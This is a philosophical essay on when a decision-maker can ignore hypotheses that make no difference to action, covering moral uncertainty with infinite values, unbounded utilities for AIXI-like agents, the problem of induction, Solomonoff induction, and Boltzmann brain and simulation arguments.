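Tarsney thinks the best way out is to say that some requirements of rationality apply to people whether or not they believe in them. Brian Weatherson has argued that there must be such requirements. If a rule applied to me only to the extent that I believed it, I would need a second rule for my doubts about the first, a third for my doubts about the second, and so on forever. Tarsney leaves open whether we should accept them.

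These difficulties mostly affect people who want to do what is really best. Nihilism causes fewer problems if utility measures only what a person prefers. The passenger on the runaway train may want to live whether or not anything is objectively valuable. Her utilities are then the same if nihilism is true, and "eject" is still her best button. If she wouldn't care what happened in a world without value, she is indifferent between her actions there, and nihilism is neutral for her. Her sum is undefined only if she neither prefers one action nor is indifferent between them.

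### Infinite value for some actions

Comparing the two directions under each theory separately was enough when both were infinitely good, but it doesn't work if only some actions have infinite value, or if some are more likely to have it than others. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong.

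Doug's expected value for lying is minus infinity, and would be even if absolutism had a weight of one in a billion, so the theory is far from neutral. Ross considers accepting this result. But according to the book, Doug should also give some weight to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong *not* to save the ten people. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so none has a defined expected value.

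Ross also suggests that a reasonable person would give such theories at most an infinitesimal weight. The book replies that if Doug gave absolutism a weight of zero, no evidence could ever change his mind, not even God announcing that absolutism is true. It argues that decision theory faces the same problem anyway, since there may be an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter, and it admits that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. This is a fair defence of taking moral uncertainty into account, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do.

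A more specific reply is that the table for Doug's choice could use a different scale. In the table, the two theories give a life the same value, so absolutism makes the lie infinitely bad by comparison. The theories could instead agree about how wrong a lie is, in which case absolutism makes saving lives infinitely less important than utilitarianism does. Suppose that on this second scale, utilitarianism gives the lie and the rescue a combined value 99 times as large as the wrongness of the lie. Doug should then lie if he gives this version of utilitarianism at least a 99th of the weight he gives absolutism.

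The rule for neutral hypotheses doesn't help with the heaven for churchgoers, because going to church affects who gets in. But if everyone enters heaven whatever they do, every action leads to the same infinite reward, and a person who compares actions hypothesis by hypothesis can ignore that reward.

### Sums that never settle

Expected utilities can also fail to exist when every hypothesis gives every action a finite value. Suppose the passenger gives half her weight to working buttons, which make "eject" worth 100 and doing nothing worth 0. She divides the other half among an endless list of hypotheses with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, under which both actions are worth 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each hypothesis on the list is neutral and adds exactly 1 to both scores. Together they add 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so both actions score infinity and tie. Leaving out a thousand of these hypotheses doesn't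 change that. (The sum is the same as in the St. Petersburg game, where a coin is worth 2 if it first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on.)

De Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that if an agent like AIXI has utilities with no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utilities have no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a program could compute, and its utility depends on what it perceives. The proof also assumes some technical conditions on how the probabilities and utilities can be calculated.

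The proof finds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. With all programs listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No program can calculate a function that stays above B from some point on. For each program on the list, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then gives the agent perceptions with at least as much utility as the program's output. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some function that a program can calculate, so B(n) exceeds 1 divided by that function for infinitely many n. Infinitely many environments therefore each add 1 or more to the sum.

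These environments show the agent the same things whatever it does, so each one is policy-neutral. Leaving them all out still leaves the sum undefined, because the same construction works with environments that give the huge utility only if the agent takes a particular next action. Comparing policies environment by environment fails too. If two policies begin with different actions, the first does much better in infinitely many environments, the second does much better in infinitely many others, and these differences have no well-defined sum.

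De Blanc admits that it is questionable to assume utility depends only on perceptions, which is like assuming that a person cares about her perception of her friends rather than her friends. His theorem doesn't directly cover someone who cares about the friends themselves. The passenger's endless list doesn't depend on that assumption, and it could be a problem for anyone with unbounded utilities.

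If utilities have fixed upper and lower limits, every sum is finite, and the cancellation proof works even with infinitely many hypotheses. But limits have the odd effect of making a decision's value depend on the past, as *Moral Uncertainty* notes. If the happiness of earlier generations has already brought the total close to the upper limit, saving a million people today adds almost nothing.

Another approach compares actions by stochastic dominance, without summing value across hypotheses. One action stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This leaves many pairs of actions unranked, but *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues that if people are uncertain enough about the background value of their options, stochastic dominance captures most of what is plausible in expected utility.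 In the passenger's case, it favors pressing "eject" even without that uncertainty. With her endless list of hypotheses, pressing "eject" rather than doing nothing raises her chance of reaching any level above 0 and up to 100 by 50 percentage points, and leaves her chance of reaching every other level the same.

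## Does the rule justify expecting the future to resemble the past?

The passenger presses "eject" because she gives some weight to the hypothesis that the buttons work. If asked why, she might answer that ejector seats have worked before. She would then be assuming that the future will resemble the past, which philosophers have long struggled to justify. The rule for neutral hypotheses seems to avoid this problem. If the world were so random that nobody could learn from the past, no choice would be better than any other, so we could ignore that possibility and act as if the past were a good guide.

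The first half of this argument is correct for simple guessing games. The conclusion doesn't follow, because patterns could fail to continue even in a world that isn't random.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in 1739. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives bread as one of his examples. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume asks what reasoning could lead us to expect this. Logic alone can't, because a loaf could look like all the others and have a different effect without contradiction. Although experience shows that such expectations have usually come true, we can't conclude that they will go on coming true without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hume attributes these expectations to habit.

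### Guessing in a random world

A flat prior makes every possible sequence of events equally likely. A commenter on the forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* says that such a prior "should actually have 0 influence on your policy", because every policy does equally well under it.

The result that every policy does equally well is called a **no-free-lunch theorem**. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories. A policy needs one guess for the first day, two for the second (one for each way the first bowl could have tasted) and four for the third, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. Every policy gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three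 histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one history.

The proof for any number of days n starts with a fixed policy, which gives each history a record of which guesses are right and which are wrong. Different histories produce different records, because when the person guesses for the first day on which two histories differ, she has seen the same things in both. She therefore makes the same guess, which is right in one history and wrong in the other. There are 2ⁿ histories and 2ⁿ possible records, so each record occurs exactly once. The number of histories with k correct guesses is therefore the number of ways to choose k days out of n, whatever the policy.

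If all the histories are equally likely, every policy gets n/2 guesses right on average. Someone who values each correct guess at 1 can therefore treat this uniform distribution as policy-neutral. Someone who cares only about a perfect score can too, because every policy has the same chance of getting one.

But this works only if a correct guess is worth the same whichever way things turn out. Like the fair coin, the uniform distribution isn't neutral for someone who has to name a probability and wants it to be accurate, and it isn't neutral for someone deciding whether to eat Hume's bread. Suppose a nourishing loaf is worth 1, a poisonous one −10 and going hungry 0. In the random world, where every loaf is equally likely to nourish or poison, eating one is worth −4.5 on average, which is a strong reason not to eat.

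### What is left when the random part drops out

Suppose she is only guessing, so she can ignore the random world and her choice depends on her other beliefs. To separate the random world from those beliefs, let m be the probability of the least probable sequence in her prior. Subtracting m from the probability of each of the 2ⁿ sequences removes a uniform distribution with total weight 2ⁿ × m and leaves her other beliefs as the remainder. Any prior over sequences of a fixed length splits this way.

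Suppose 1 stands for a tasty bowl and 0 for a bad one, and she assigns a probability of 0.3 to the sequence 111 and 0.1 to each of the other seven three-bowl sequences.

| Sequence | Prior | Uniform part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 110 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The other six together | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

After two tasty bowls, only 111 and 110 are still possible. The uniform part gives them equal weight and drops out. The remainder is entirely on 111, so she should guess that the third bowl will be tasty. (The probability is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%.)

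If the two weights are swapped, so that 110 has 0.3 and 111 has 0.1, the uniform part still has a weight of 0.8 and still drops out. But the remainder is on 110, so she should guess that the third bowl will be bad. Someone who expects patterns to break can therefore ignore the random world just as easily as someone who expects them to continue. The guess that the third bowl will be good depends on having given more weight to 111 than to 110 in the first place, and Hume was asking what could justify that.

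In any case, we don't need the rule to deal with a world that has been random all along. Such a world would produce twenty nourishing loaves in a row only about once in a million tries, so ordinary evidence soon makes it improbable. Evidence is less help against the possibility that things will change tomorrow. Consider three hypotheses:

- Bread always nourishes.
- Bread nourishes until today, and from tomorrow each loaf is equally likely to nourish or poison.
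- Bread nourishes until today, and from tomorrow it always poisons.

All three hypotheses give the same probability to what happened with every loaf anyone has eaten, so updating on that evidence never changes the odds between them. The rule does let someone who is only guessing about tomorrow's loaf ignore the second hypothesis, because it is neutral from now on. But the first and third hypotheses recommend opposite guesses, and the odds between them are still what they were before anyone ate any bread.

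### Can ignorance supply the weights?

Treating all possibilities equally doesn't settle those odds, because the result depends on which possibilities she treats equally. If she treats all sequences equally, she gets the uniform distribution and learns nothing about the next bowl from past ones. But she could suppose that each bowl has the same unknown chance of being tasty, and treat all values of that chance between 0 and 1 equally, as the French mathematician Laplace did for similar problems. Then 111 and 000 each have probability 1/4, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. The uniform part has a weight of 2/3, and the remainder is split evenly between 111 and 000. After two tasty bowls, she again gives a third a 75% probability.

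So, as with the colours of the book cover, a prior that looks like ignorance can rule out learning from experience or support it, depending on how she divides up the possibilities.

David Wolpert, who proved some of the original no-free-lunch theorems, argues that the uniform distribution has a special status because it is the average case. For any two learning methods, each beats the other under equally many of the possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this raises the same problem again, since Wolpert now needs a reason for giving all the priors equal weight. They add that the uniform distribution is a strong assumption. Over infinite sequences, it gives probability 1 to the claim that in the long run exactly half of all bowls are tasty and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

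Some defend a weaker theorem that doesn't need the uniform distribution. In most standard learning problems, any method that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another such method does well. A person therefore has to bring something besides data, such as a prior. She may have good reasons for her prior that are specific to her problem. A baker, for example, knows enough about flour and yeast to think it very improbable that bread will suddenly become poisonous. But this knowledge also comes from past experience, so anyone who wants to justify all of it at once still faces Hume's question.

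### Reichenbach's wager

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, tries to manage without such weights. He accepts both of Hume's arguments but thinks Hume demanded too much. He wants to show that we have good reason to use induction, even without proof that it will work, because it will work if any method can. Similarly, suppose a doctor tells a gravely ill man that she doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but that if anything can, an operation will. That gives the man good reason to have the operation.

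Reichenbach takes the aim of induction to be finding the long-run frequency of a kind of event. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* gives the example of the death cap, a poisonous mushroom. If 800 of the first 1,000 people who eat one die, the frequency of death so far is 0.8. The frequency has a limit p if, for any band around p, however narrow, the frequency eventually stays inside it as cases accumulate. Reichenbach's method, which philosophers now call the **straight rule**, is to estimate that the limit is close to the frequency observed so far, and to revise the estimate as more cases come in.

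If there is a limit, the straight rule will eventually find it, because its estimates are the observed frequencies, which by definition settle around the limit. If there is no limit, no method can find one. So if any method succeeds, the straight rule will.

Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, presents this as a decision between two options.

| | A limit exists | No limit exists |
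|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Certain to find it eventually | Fails |
| Don't use induction | May find it | Fails |

Using induction is better in the first column and no worse in the second. In decision theory, this means that using induction *dominates* not using it, so we can choose it without any idea of how likely a limit is.

Cancellation and dominance are different arguments, though both use the second column, where the options are equal. Cancellation lets us delete such a column, but we still need weights for the rest. Dominance needs no weights, but it works only if one option is at least as good as the others in *every* column. No option meets that condition for the third bowl of oatmeal, because guessing "tasty" is better under 111 and guessing "bad" is better under 110. We therefore need to know which of 111 and 110 is more probable.

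Reichenbach avoids this problem by changing the aim to eventually finding the limit of a frequency. What happens at any finite number of breakfasts has no effect on that limit, so someone with only this aim doesn't mind being wrong tomorrow, though most people do. As Shaffer reports, the philosopher Laurence BonJour objects that the argument gives us no reason to think any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Reichenbach would agree, since he calls a prediction a wager and claims only that induction gives us "the best wager we can lay".

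### Is it the best wager?

The straight rule guarantees nothing about any finite period. Suppose the first thousand bowls are tasty, and from then on tasty and bad bowls alternate. The proportion of tasty bowls has a limit of 0.5, but the estimate after a thousand bowls is 1, and it takes another 9,000 bowls to fall to 0.55. Nobody can tell from the bowls observed so far how far the estimate is from the limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the reply that a method without guaranteed success in the long run can't have it in the short run either, so we should at least require long-run success.

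Converging on the limiting frequency, if there is one, is a reasonable minimum for a rule, but far too many rules meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the straight rule with a rival that also converges on the limit, because the correction it adds shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows. If a coin's first toss is heads, the straight rule estimates the limiting frequency of heads at 1 and the rival estimates it at 0. After three heads in eight tosses, the estimates are 0.375 and about 0.41.

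A much stranger rival is to estimate the exact opposite of what has happened until a billion observations are in, and then switch to the straight rule. Its estimates also converge to the limit whenever one exists, so the straight rule doesn't dominate it, although anyone who followed it would be badly wrong all her life.

Reichenbach replies that the straight rule carries the smallest risk and is the simplest to use, and that the choice doesn't matter much because all these rules eventually converge. The philosopher Franz Huber compares them to different systems of rules for deductive logic, which we choose between for convenience. But those systems all justify the same inferences, whereas the billion-observation rule and the straight rule lead to different expectations today. Simplicity may be a good reason to prefer the straight rule, but then it plays the same role as the weights in the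 oatmeal example.

Briesen also points out that people can decline to predict. If there is no limit, someone who suspends judgment avoids the false beliefs that induction would produce. The options in the second column of the table are then no longer equal, just as pressing a stiff button is worse than doing nothing if the buttons are fake. Briesen replies that we have to make predictions to survive, so suspending judgment is often not a real option. This practical reason doesn't help with questions that nobody needs to answer.

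Briesen considers the most damaging objection to be that other methods might succeed where a frequency has no limit. A soothsayer could correctly predict each death from mushrooms even if the frequency of deaths never settled down. A simple rule can also succeed without a limit. In a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, so it has no limit. But anyone who always guesses that the next item will be the same as the last makes at most ten mistakes in the first 1,023 guesses.

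Reichenbach answers that we could apply induction to the soothsayer. If she is reliable, the frequency of her correct predictions has a limit, and the straight rule will converge on it. This shows that induction is a good way to choose between methods, but not that we should use it to predict mushrooms.

### Keeping score of methods

Briesen describes two ways of completing the argument. His own is to apply the straight rule to the records of different methods to find out which are reliable. Science has a better record than soothsayers, so we should use science's inductive methods. The argument isn't circular, he says, because the case for the straight rule at the level of methods is a matter of logic. But the objections about finite time and rival rules apply at this level too, because science's good record so far is compatible with any future record.

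The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a "meta-inductivist" who predicts by taking a weighted average of other forecasters' predictions. Each forecaster's weight is the amount by which her success rate so far exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, and those who have done no better get no weight. Simply copying whoever was right last time can fail, because if two forecasters always disagree and take turns being right, each is right half the time but the copier is always wrong. In the long run, Schurz's method does at least as well as the best forecaster available, whatever happens, and it has guarantees for the short run as well.

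This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. If all sequences are equally likely, the meta-inductivist and all the other forecasters have the same expected score. Schurz's guarantee only compares the meta-inductivist with the forecasters she can consult, and choosing them is a lot like choosing a prior. Suppose one forecaster always predicts a tasty bowl and another predicts two tasty bowls and then a bad one. After two tasty bowls, they have identical records and get equal weights, so their average prediction gives the third bowl a 50% chance of being tasty. Adding another forecaster who predicts three tasty bowls would raise that to about 67%.

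Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, tries to rule out forecasters like the second one. He argues that we have nothing to lose by using a method that has predicted well so far, provided it is the only one that has. If reliable prediction is possible, a reliable method must have succeeded in the past, and if it isn't possible, using the method does no harm. To deal with rival methods, he considers a dumbbell that weighs "thrine" pounds, which means 3 until 11 p.m. and 9 after that. Before 11 p.m., checking the clock has never affected a prediction. Huegerich therefore doesn't count it as part of the method that succeeded, which leaves only the prediction of 3 pounds. By the same reasoning, he would exclude the planned switch to a bad third bowl.

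Most people would agree with Huegerich about the dumbbell, but his rule depends on how we describe the methods. The example comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He pointed out that if we start with strange words that change their meaning at a certain time, we can define the ordinary words from them by mentioning that time (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who grew up with such words would need a clock to predict "three" but not to predict "thrine". Huegerich's rule therefore gives the right answer only if we already know which words describe a pattern that continues.

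### Does one lose anything by considering only computable hypotheses?

People sometimes make a similar argument for **Solomonoff induction**, an ideal method of prediction that uses the same kind of hypotheses and weights as AIXI but takes no actions. It considers only computable hypotheses, meaning ones a program could calculate, although the world might not be computable. The argument is that any systematic method people could use to predict the world is computable, so they lose nothing by leaving out all other hypotheses.

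A theorem supports this. Suppose a rival method assigns probabilities to sequences using a program k bits long. Solomonoff induction includes the rival among its hypotheses with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so it gives any sequence at least about 2⁻ᵏ times the probability the rival gives it. This holds however long the sequence is and whether or not a program could generate it. Evidence can therefore never favour the rival over Solomonoff induction by a factor of more than about 2ᵏ.

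The argument for leaving out uncomputable worlds is closer to Schurz's than to the rule for neutral hypotheses, because it compares one way of predicting with all the others that people could use. Uncomputable worlds need not be neutral. Suppose two machines display the same endless string of digits, which no program could calculate. Anyone who looks at the first machine can predict the second, so it matters which digit she bets on. We can still leave this world out, because "copy the first machine" is a computable method, and Solomonoff induction already includes it.

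How much one could lose depends on how one scores predictions. With the base-2 logarithmic score, Solomonoff induction falls behind the rival by a total of at most about k points, even over infinitely many predictions. If k is 300, the maximum loss is about the same as from giving a probability of one half to each of 300 events that the rival predicted with certainty. That loss is negligible when averaged over infinitely many predictions, but 300 such mistakes could be more than a person can withstand.

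If the score is the number of correct guesses, the loss can grow without limit. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* mentions sequences on which Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever. We can build one by making each new bit the one to which Solomonoff induction gives the lower probability. Someone who always guesses the more probable bit is then wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 1 is right about half the time in the long run. If she did reliably better than that, a program could use the surplus of 1s to forecast the sequence, and by the theorem Solomonoff induction would have to give high probabilities to the right bits, which it never does. The theorem still holds for this sequence because the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the two bits get closer and closer to 50%, even though the wrong bit always has the slightly higher one.

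No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so in practice people can use only approximations, which the theorem doesn't cover. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence. We can build such a sequence by running the method and making each bit the opposite of its guess. The method then gets every bit wrong, although another program predicts the sequence perfectly. Anyone who says that only computable methods matter, because we can use only those, should apply the same standard to Solomonoff induction.

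Even in its ideal form, Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses by program length, which depends on the programming language. In most languages, "print 1 forever" is shorter than "print 1 twice, then 0 forever". But we could design a language with a single short instruction for the second sequence and none for the first. After two 1s, Solomonoff induction in that language could give 0 the higher probability, though it would soon favor 1 if more 1s followed. Both languages leave out the same uncomputable hypotheses, but the prediction for the third bit depends on which language we chose.

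## Can one ignore the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain or living in a simulation?

Anyone who learns from the past relies on her memories of it. If she is a Boltzmann brain, the past she remembers never happened, because her brain and its memories formed by chance a moment ago. She can ignore this possibility in many choices, since such a brain can do almost nothing before it falls apart. But the little it can do sometimes matters, and someone in a simulation that runs for years can do far more. She also can't infer how likely either possibility is from the fact that she ignores it when making a choice.

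### Where would Boltzmann brains come from?

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann helped to explain why disorder tends to increase. Gas spreads through a room because its particles have far more ways of being spread out than of being bunched up. They could still bunch up by chance, but *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) explains that the probability of such a fluctuation shrinks exponentially with the amount of order it creates. In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be as disordered as possible, and that we might live in a rare fluctuation the size of a galaxy. Arthur Eddington saw in 1931 that this suggestion has a problem, because small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. Observers in such a universe should therefore find no more order around them than their own existence requires, and the smallest fluctuation that can think is a lone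 brain.

The worry about Boltzmann brains returned when astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it keeps speeding up forever, space will empty out but stay slightly above absolute zero, and objects will very occasionally form from the vacuum. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) gives the example of a brain that appears with all of a person's memories and believes it has just eaten a sandwich.

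Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each as big as the part of ours that we can see. One lasts only as long as ours has so far and almost certainly never contains a Boltzmann brain. The other lasts so long that its particles eventually return to their earlier arrangements. The number of Boltzmann brains it produces has more than 10^121 digits, while the number of ordinary observers has at most 125 digits. This comparison depends mainly on how long the universe lasts and whether the fluctuations that produce Boltzmann brains happen at all, and hardly on the details of what counts as a brain.

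Nobody knows which kind of universe ours is. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that the vacuum of an empty, expanding universe settles into a quantum state in which nothing changes, so no brains form. Space might also decay into a different state before any brains appear. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) still treats Boltzmann brains as an obvious obstacle for a universe that repeats itself, and proposes a way around it in which small fluctuations are relatively less common.

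### What can a brain do in its last second?

The forum commenter who would mark "I am a Boltzmann brain" as false assumed that nothing such a brain does can matter. Another commenter replied that a Boltzmann brain should spend its remaining fraction of a second on the most enjoyable thoughts it can find. If the brain's own experience matters, the reply is right, and the hypothesis makes no difference at all to what one should do only if the brain disappears before its decision can affect what it feels.

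The researcher Stuart Armstrong puts this into a formula. Let p be the probability that a person is a Boltzmann brain at this moment. Let U(a) be how well the outside world goes, by her standards, if she takes action a, and H(a) how happy she is. The subscript B marks the same quantities for a Boltzmann brain that takes the action. For someone who follows causal decision theory,

EU(a) = p × [U_B(a) + H_B(a)] + (1 − p) × [U(a) + H(a)]

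A brain that lasts ten seconds or less has practically no effect on the outside world, so U_B(a) is about the same for every action and drops out:

p × H_B(a) + (1 − p) × [U(a) + H(a)]

The brain's happiness, H_B(a), stays in the sum because it depends on what the brain decides.

Suppose a woman who seems to be driving home wonders whether to close her eyes and enjoy a daydream. If she is a Boltzmann brain, there is no road, and indulging herself gains 0.1. If she is an ordinary driver, it costs her 50 on average, because she may crash. At p = 0.99, the daydream changes her expected utility by

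0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 50 = −0.401

so she should watch the road. At p = 0.999, the change is

0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 50 = +0.0499

and she should close her eyes. The two options tie at about 99.8%. If she leaves the hypothesis out, she watches the road in both cases. At 0.999 that is the wrong choice, though she loses only 0.05, within the bound for nearly neutral hypotheses.

These figures assume that a Boltzmann brain lasts long enough to decide and then feel the result. Armstrong counts only brains that last at least a second and whose decisions cause what they experience next. He thinks most brains from quantum fluctuations fail the first condition, and is less sure about the second. Suppose only one Boltzmann brain in a million meets both. The rest are neutral and cancel out, so at p = 0.999 the driver gains about 0.0000001 from the daydream and still loses 0.05.

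But one in a million is too low if she gets her probabilities by counting brains. In Carroll's long-lived universe, brains that last a minute are much rarer than brains that last an instant, but they would still vastly outnumber all the ordinary people who ever live. A driver who thought she was equally likely to be any of these brains or people would close her eyes. So even with the rule for neutral hypotheses, she has to ask how likely she is to be a Boltzmann brain, at least when her own feelings are at stake. She doesn't have to ask when she chooses between two charities and would enjoy giving to either one equally.

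### When other brains decide as she does

Armstrong gives a second formula for people who follow **functional decision theory**. They choose as if they were settling what their way of deciding will produce wherever it is at work, including in other brains. Suppose such a person also wants as much happiness in the world as possible, whoever has it. If the other brains are short-lived, she should compare her actions by

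U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b) × H_b(a), summed over the brains b that do a if and only if she does

P(b) is the probability that brain b exists, not the probability that the driver is b. So she could be certain that she is an ordinary human and still have a reason to daydream. If each brain whose decisions match hers gains 0.1, the total gain outweighs the loss of 50 once she expects more than 500 such brains to exist. These brains need not be exact copies of her.

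It doesn't follow that she should be cheerful all day for the sake of her Boltzmann copies. Suppose that 1,000 brains flash into existence, identical to her except that half are happy and half are sad. Her mood determines which half are her exact duplicates, but 500 are happy either way. Armstrong compares this to a letter in which Omega, the truthful being from the train example, tells her that she has termites if and only if she won't send £1,000. Paying doesn't get rid of any termites, and affects only the circumstances in which Omega would send such a letter.

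Her decision matters to other brains only if they last long enough to go through the same reasoning and then feel the effects. Armstrong concludes that she should take them into account only while she is thinking about Boltzmann brains in this way, because the rest of the time her moods make no difference to theirs.

### Why simulations are different

The worry about simulations comes from a similar argument. Bostrom (2001) argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

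*Is there a principled reason to worry about being in a simulation*, a forum discussion, compares the two arguments. The first starts from the premise that most beings with your experiences are simulated, and the second from the premise that most are Boltzmann brains. Both also assume that you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the beings with your experiences. The discussion asks why anyone should worry about being simulated but not about being a Boltzmann brain.

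Suppose the driver is in a simulation that has run for decades, follows ordinary laws of cause and effect, and contains other people who can feel. If she closes her eyes, she may still crash, spend months in pain and injure somebody, so her choice matters about as much as it would in the ordinary world. She can still often ignore the simulation hypothesis, because it gives her actions nearly the same values as the ordinary hypothesis does and so recommends the same choice.

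In some other simulations, she should choose differently. Suppose she can spend some money on a holiday next month, worth 10 to her, or put it into a pension that will be worth 30. She should save in the ordinary world, and also in a simulation that will last her whole life. In a simulation that somebody will switch off at the end of the year, the holiday is still worth 10 and the pension is worth nothing. She should take the holiday if she gives the short simulation a probability of more than two thirds. Few people would go that high, but their reason for ignoring the short simulation is then that it is improbable, not that it makes no difference to action.

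She therefore can't set aside "I am in a simulation" in one step, because it covers too many cases. She has to ask how long the simulation might last, whether the other people in it have feelings, and whether anyone outside responds to what she does.

### Ignoring a hypothesis without disbelieving it

Even when a hypothesis is neutral, a person who sets it aside learns nothing about whether it is true. Suppose an astronomer is considering a theory on which the universe is large enough to contain many Boltzmann brains. She gives these probabilities to her own situation:

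| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large universe, and she is a Boltzmann brain | 0.899 |
| Large universe, and she is an ordinary human | 0.001 |
| Small universe, and she is an ordinary human | 0.1 |

Somebody seems to offer her a ticket that pays 100 if the universe is large. If she is a Boltzmann brain, there is no ticket and no seller, so the first row is neutral (provided that she doesn't enjoy betting). She leaves that row out, and the chance of a large universe among the remaining rows is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. She should pay no more than about 1 for the ticket. But if somebody asks her whether the universe is large, her honest answer is still that there is a 90% chance it is.

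The 1% figure is her probability for a large universe only on the assumption that she is an ordinary human. Cosmologists and philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether 90% is a reasonable degree of belief.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts the kind of argument that leads to such numbers. Suppose our knowledge of physics makes it very likely that there will be simulated people in the future and very unlikely that there are any now. If we count everyone in history, it seems that we are probably simulated. But the same physics implies that we are not, since we know we aren't living in the future. He sees a similar problem in the argument about Boltzmann brains. A defender could answer that a simulated person would feel just as sure of the date. Schwarz says that something must be wrong with this kind of argument, but that it isn't obvious what.

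### Can the belief survive its own consequences?

The theory implies a large universe in which most observers are Boltzmann brains. Carroll thinks it isn't quite right to reject the theory as improbable on the grounds that we are not Boltzmann brains, because we can't observe that we are not random fluctuations. Suppose an astronomer looks twice at the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and finds it still there the second time. This would be astonishing if everything around her were a fluctuation. But in a large universe, most observers who *remember* checking twice are fluctuations too, and their memories of checking are false.

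Carroll's own objection is that such theories are **cognitively unstable**, meaning that no one can consistently hold both that such a theory is true and that they have good reasons to believe it. The astronomer believes the theory because of what she has learned about physics. If the theory is true, that knowledge probably arose in her brain by chance, so she has no reason to trust it or the theory based on it.

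Carroll admits that we might be Boltzmann brains. He nevertheless recommends giving theories that imply we probably are a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, "if only on pragmatic grounds". In practice this resembles treating the hypothesis as false, but his reason is that believing it would destroy the grounds for the belief. If that reason is a good one, it counts against the whole cosmological theory, whereas the fact that being a Boltzmann brain makes no difference to action does not.

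*Boltzmann Brains, Evil Demons, and Why It’s Occasionally a Good Idea* (a 2017 blog post) objects that doubts of this kind arise in any universe. Even in a small one, we could be brains in jars or victims of an evil demon, so cognitive instability is no reason to prefer one cosmology to another. But Carroll points out that we have no particular evidence for the demon, so it seems reasonable to start by trusting our senses. In the Boltzmann brain case, a theory we reached by trusting our senses predicts that they mislead us.

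Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing that a Bayesian should need a special principle about instability, and argues that ordinary updating is enough. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, supports this with the example of a woman who swallows what she takes to be aspirin, then reads on the bottle that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If she thinks her eyes are fine, she has reason to believe the label, but believing it gives her reason to distrust it.

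Elga shows that she isn't trapped, because her probabilities settle what to think. What matters is how likely she was to see those words under each explanation:

- If she was certain beforehand that nothing except Labelscramble could make her see them, she should conclude that she has taken it. She doesn't have to trust her eyes to reach this conclusion.
- If many odd explanations were possible and all made the words about equally likely, she should conclude that something odd is going on, without putting much trust in any one explanation.
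- If Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, and one of the other explanations is that somebody has mixed up the labels of real drugs, she has almost certainly not taken it. Random characters hardly ever spell out a sensible label.

The last case is the most like ours. Chance can give a Boltzmann brain almost any experience, and Elga reports an argument that hardly any of these experiences are as orderly as a human life. Suppose the astronomer starts with equal probabilities for being an ordinary human in a small universe and being a Boltzmann brain in a large one, and that her exact evidence has a probability of 10^−20 on the first hypothesis and 10^−40 on the second. The second hypothesis then has a probability of about one in 10^20. A driver with probabilities like these should keep her eyes on the road, and the astronomer should conclude that the universe is small,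 even though her evidence about cosmology seemed to favour a large one.

This calculation assumes that in a large universe the astronomer is very probably a Boltzmann brain. If she rejects that assumption, Elga sees nothing unstable in believing that she is an ordinary human in a large universe. He doesn't try to settle which response is right. His argument undermines Carroll's claim that the belief must defeat itself, but it relies on the probabilities of having certain experiences, and nobody knows how to calculate those probabilities.

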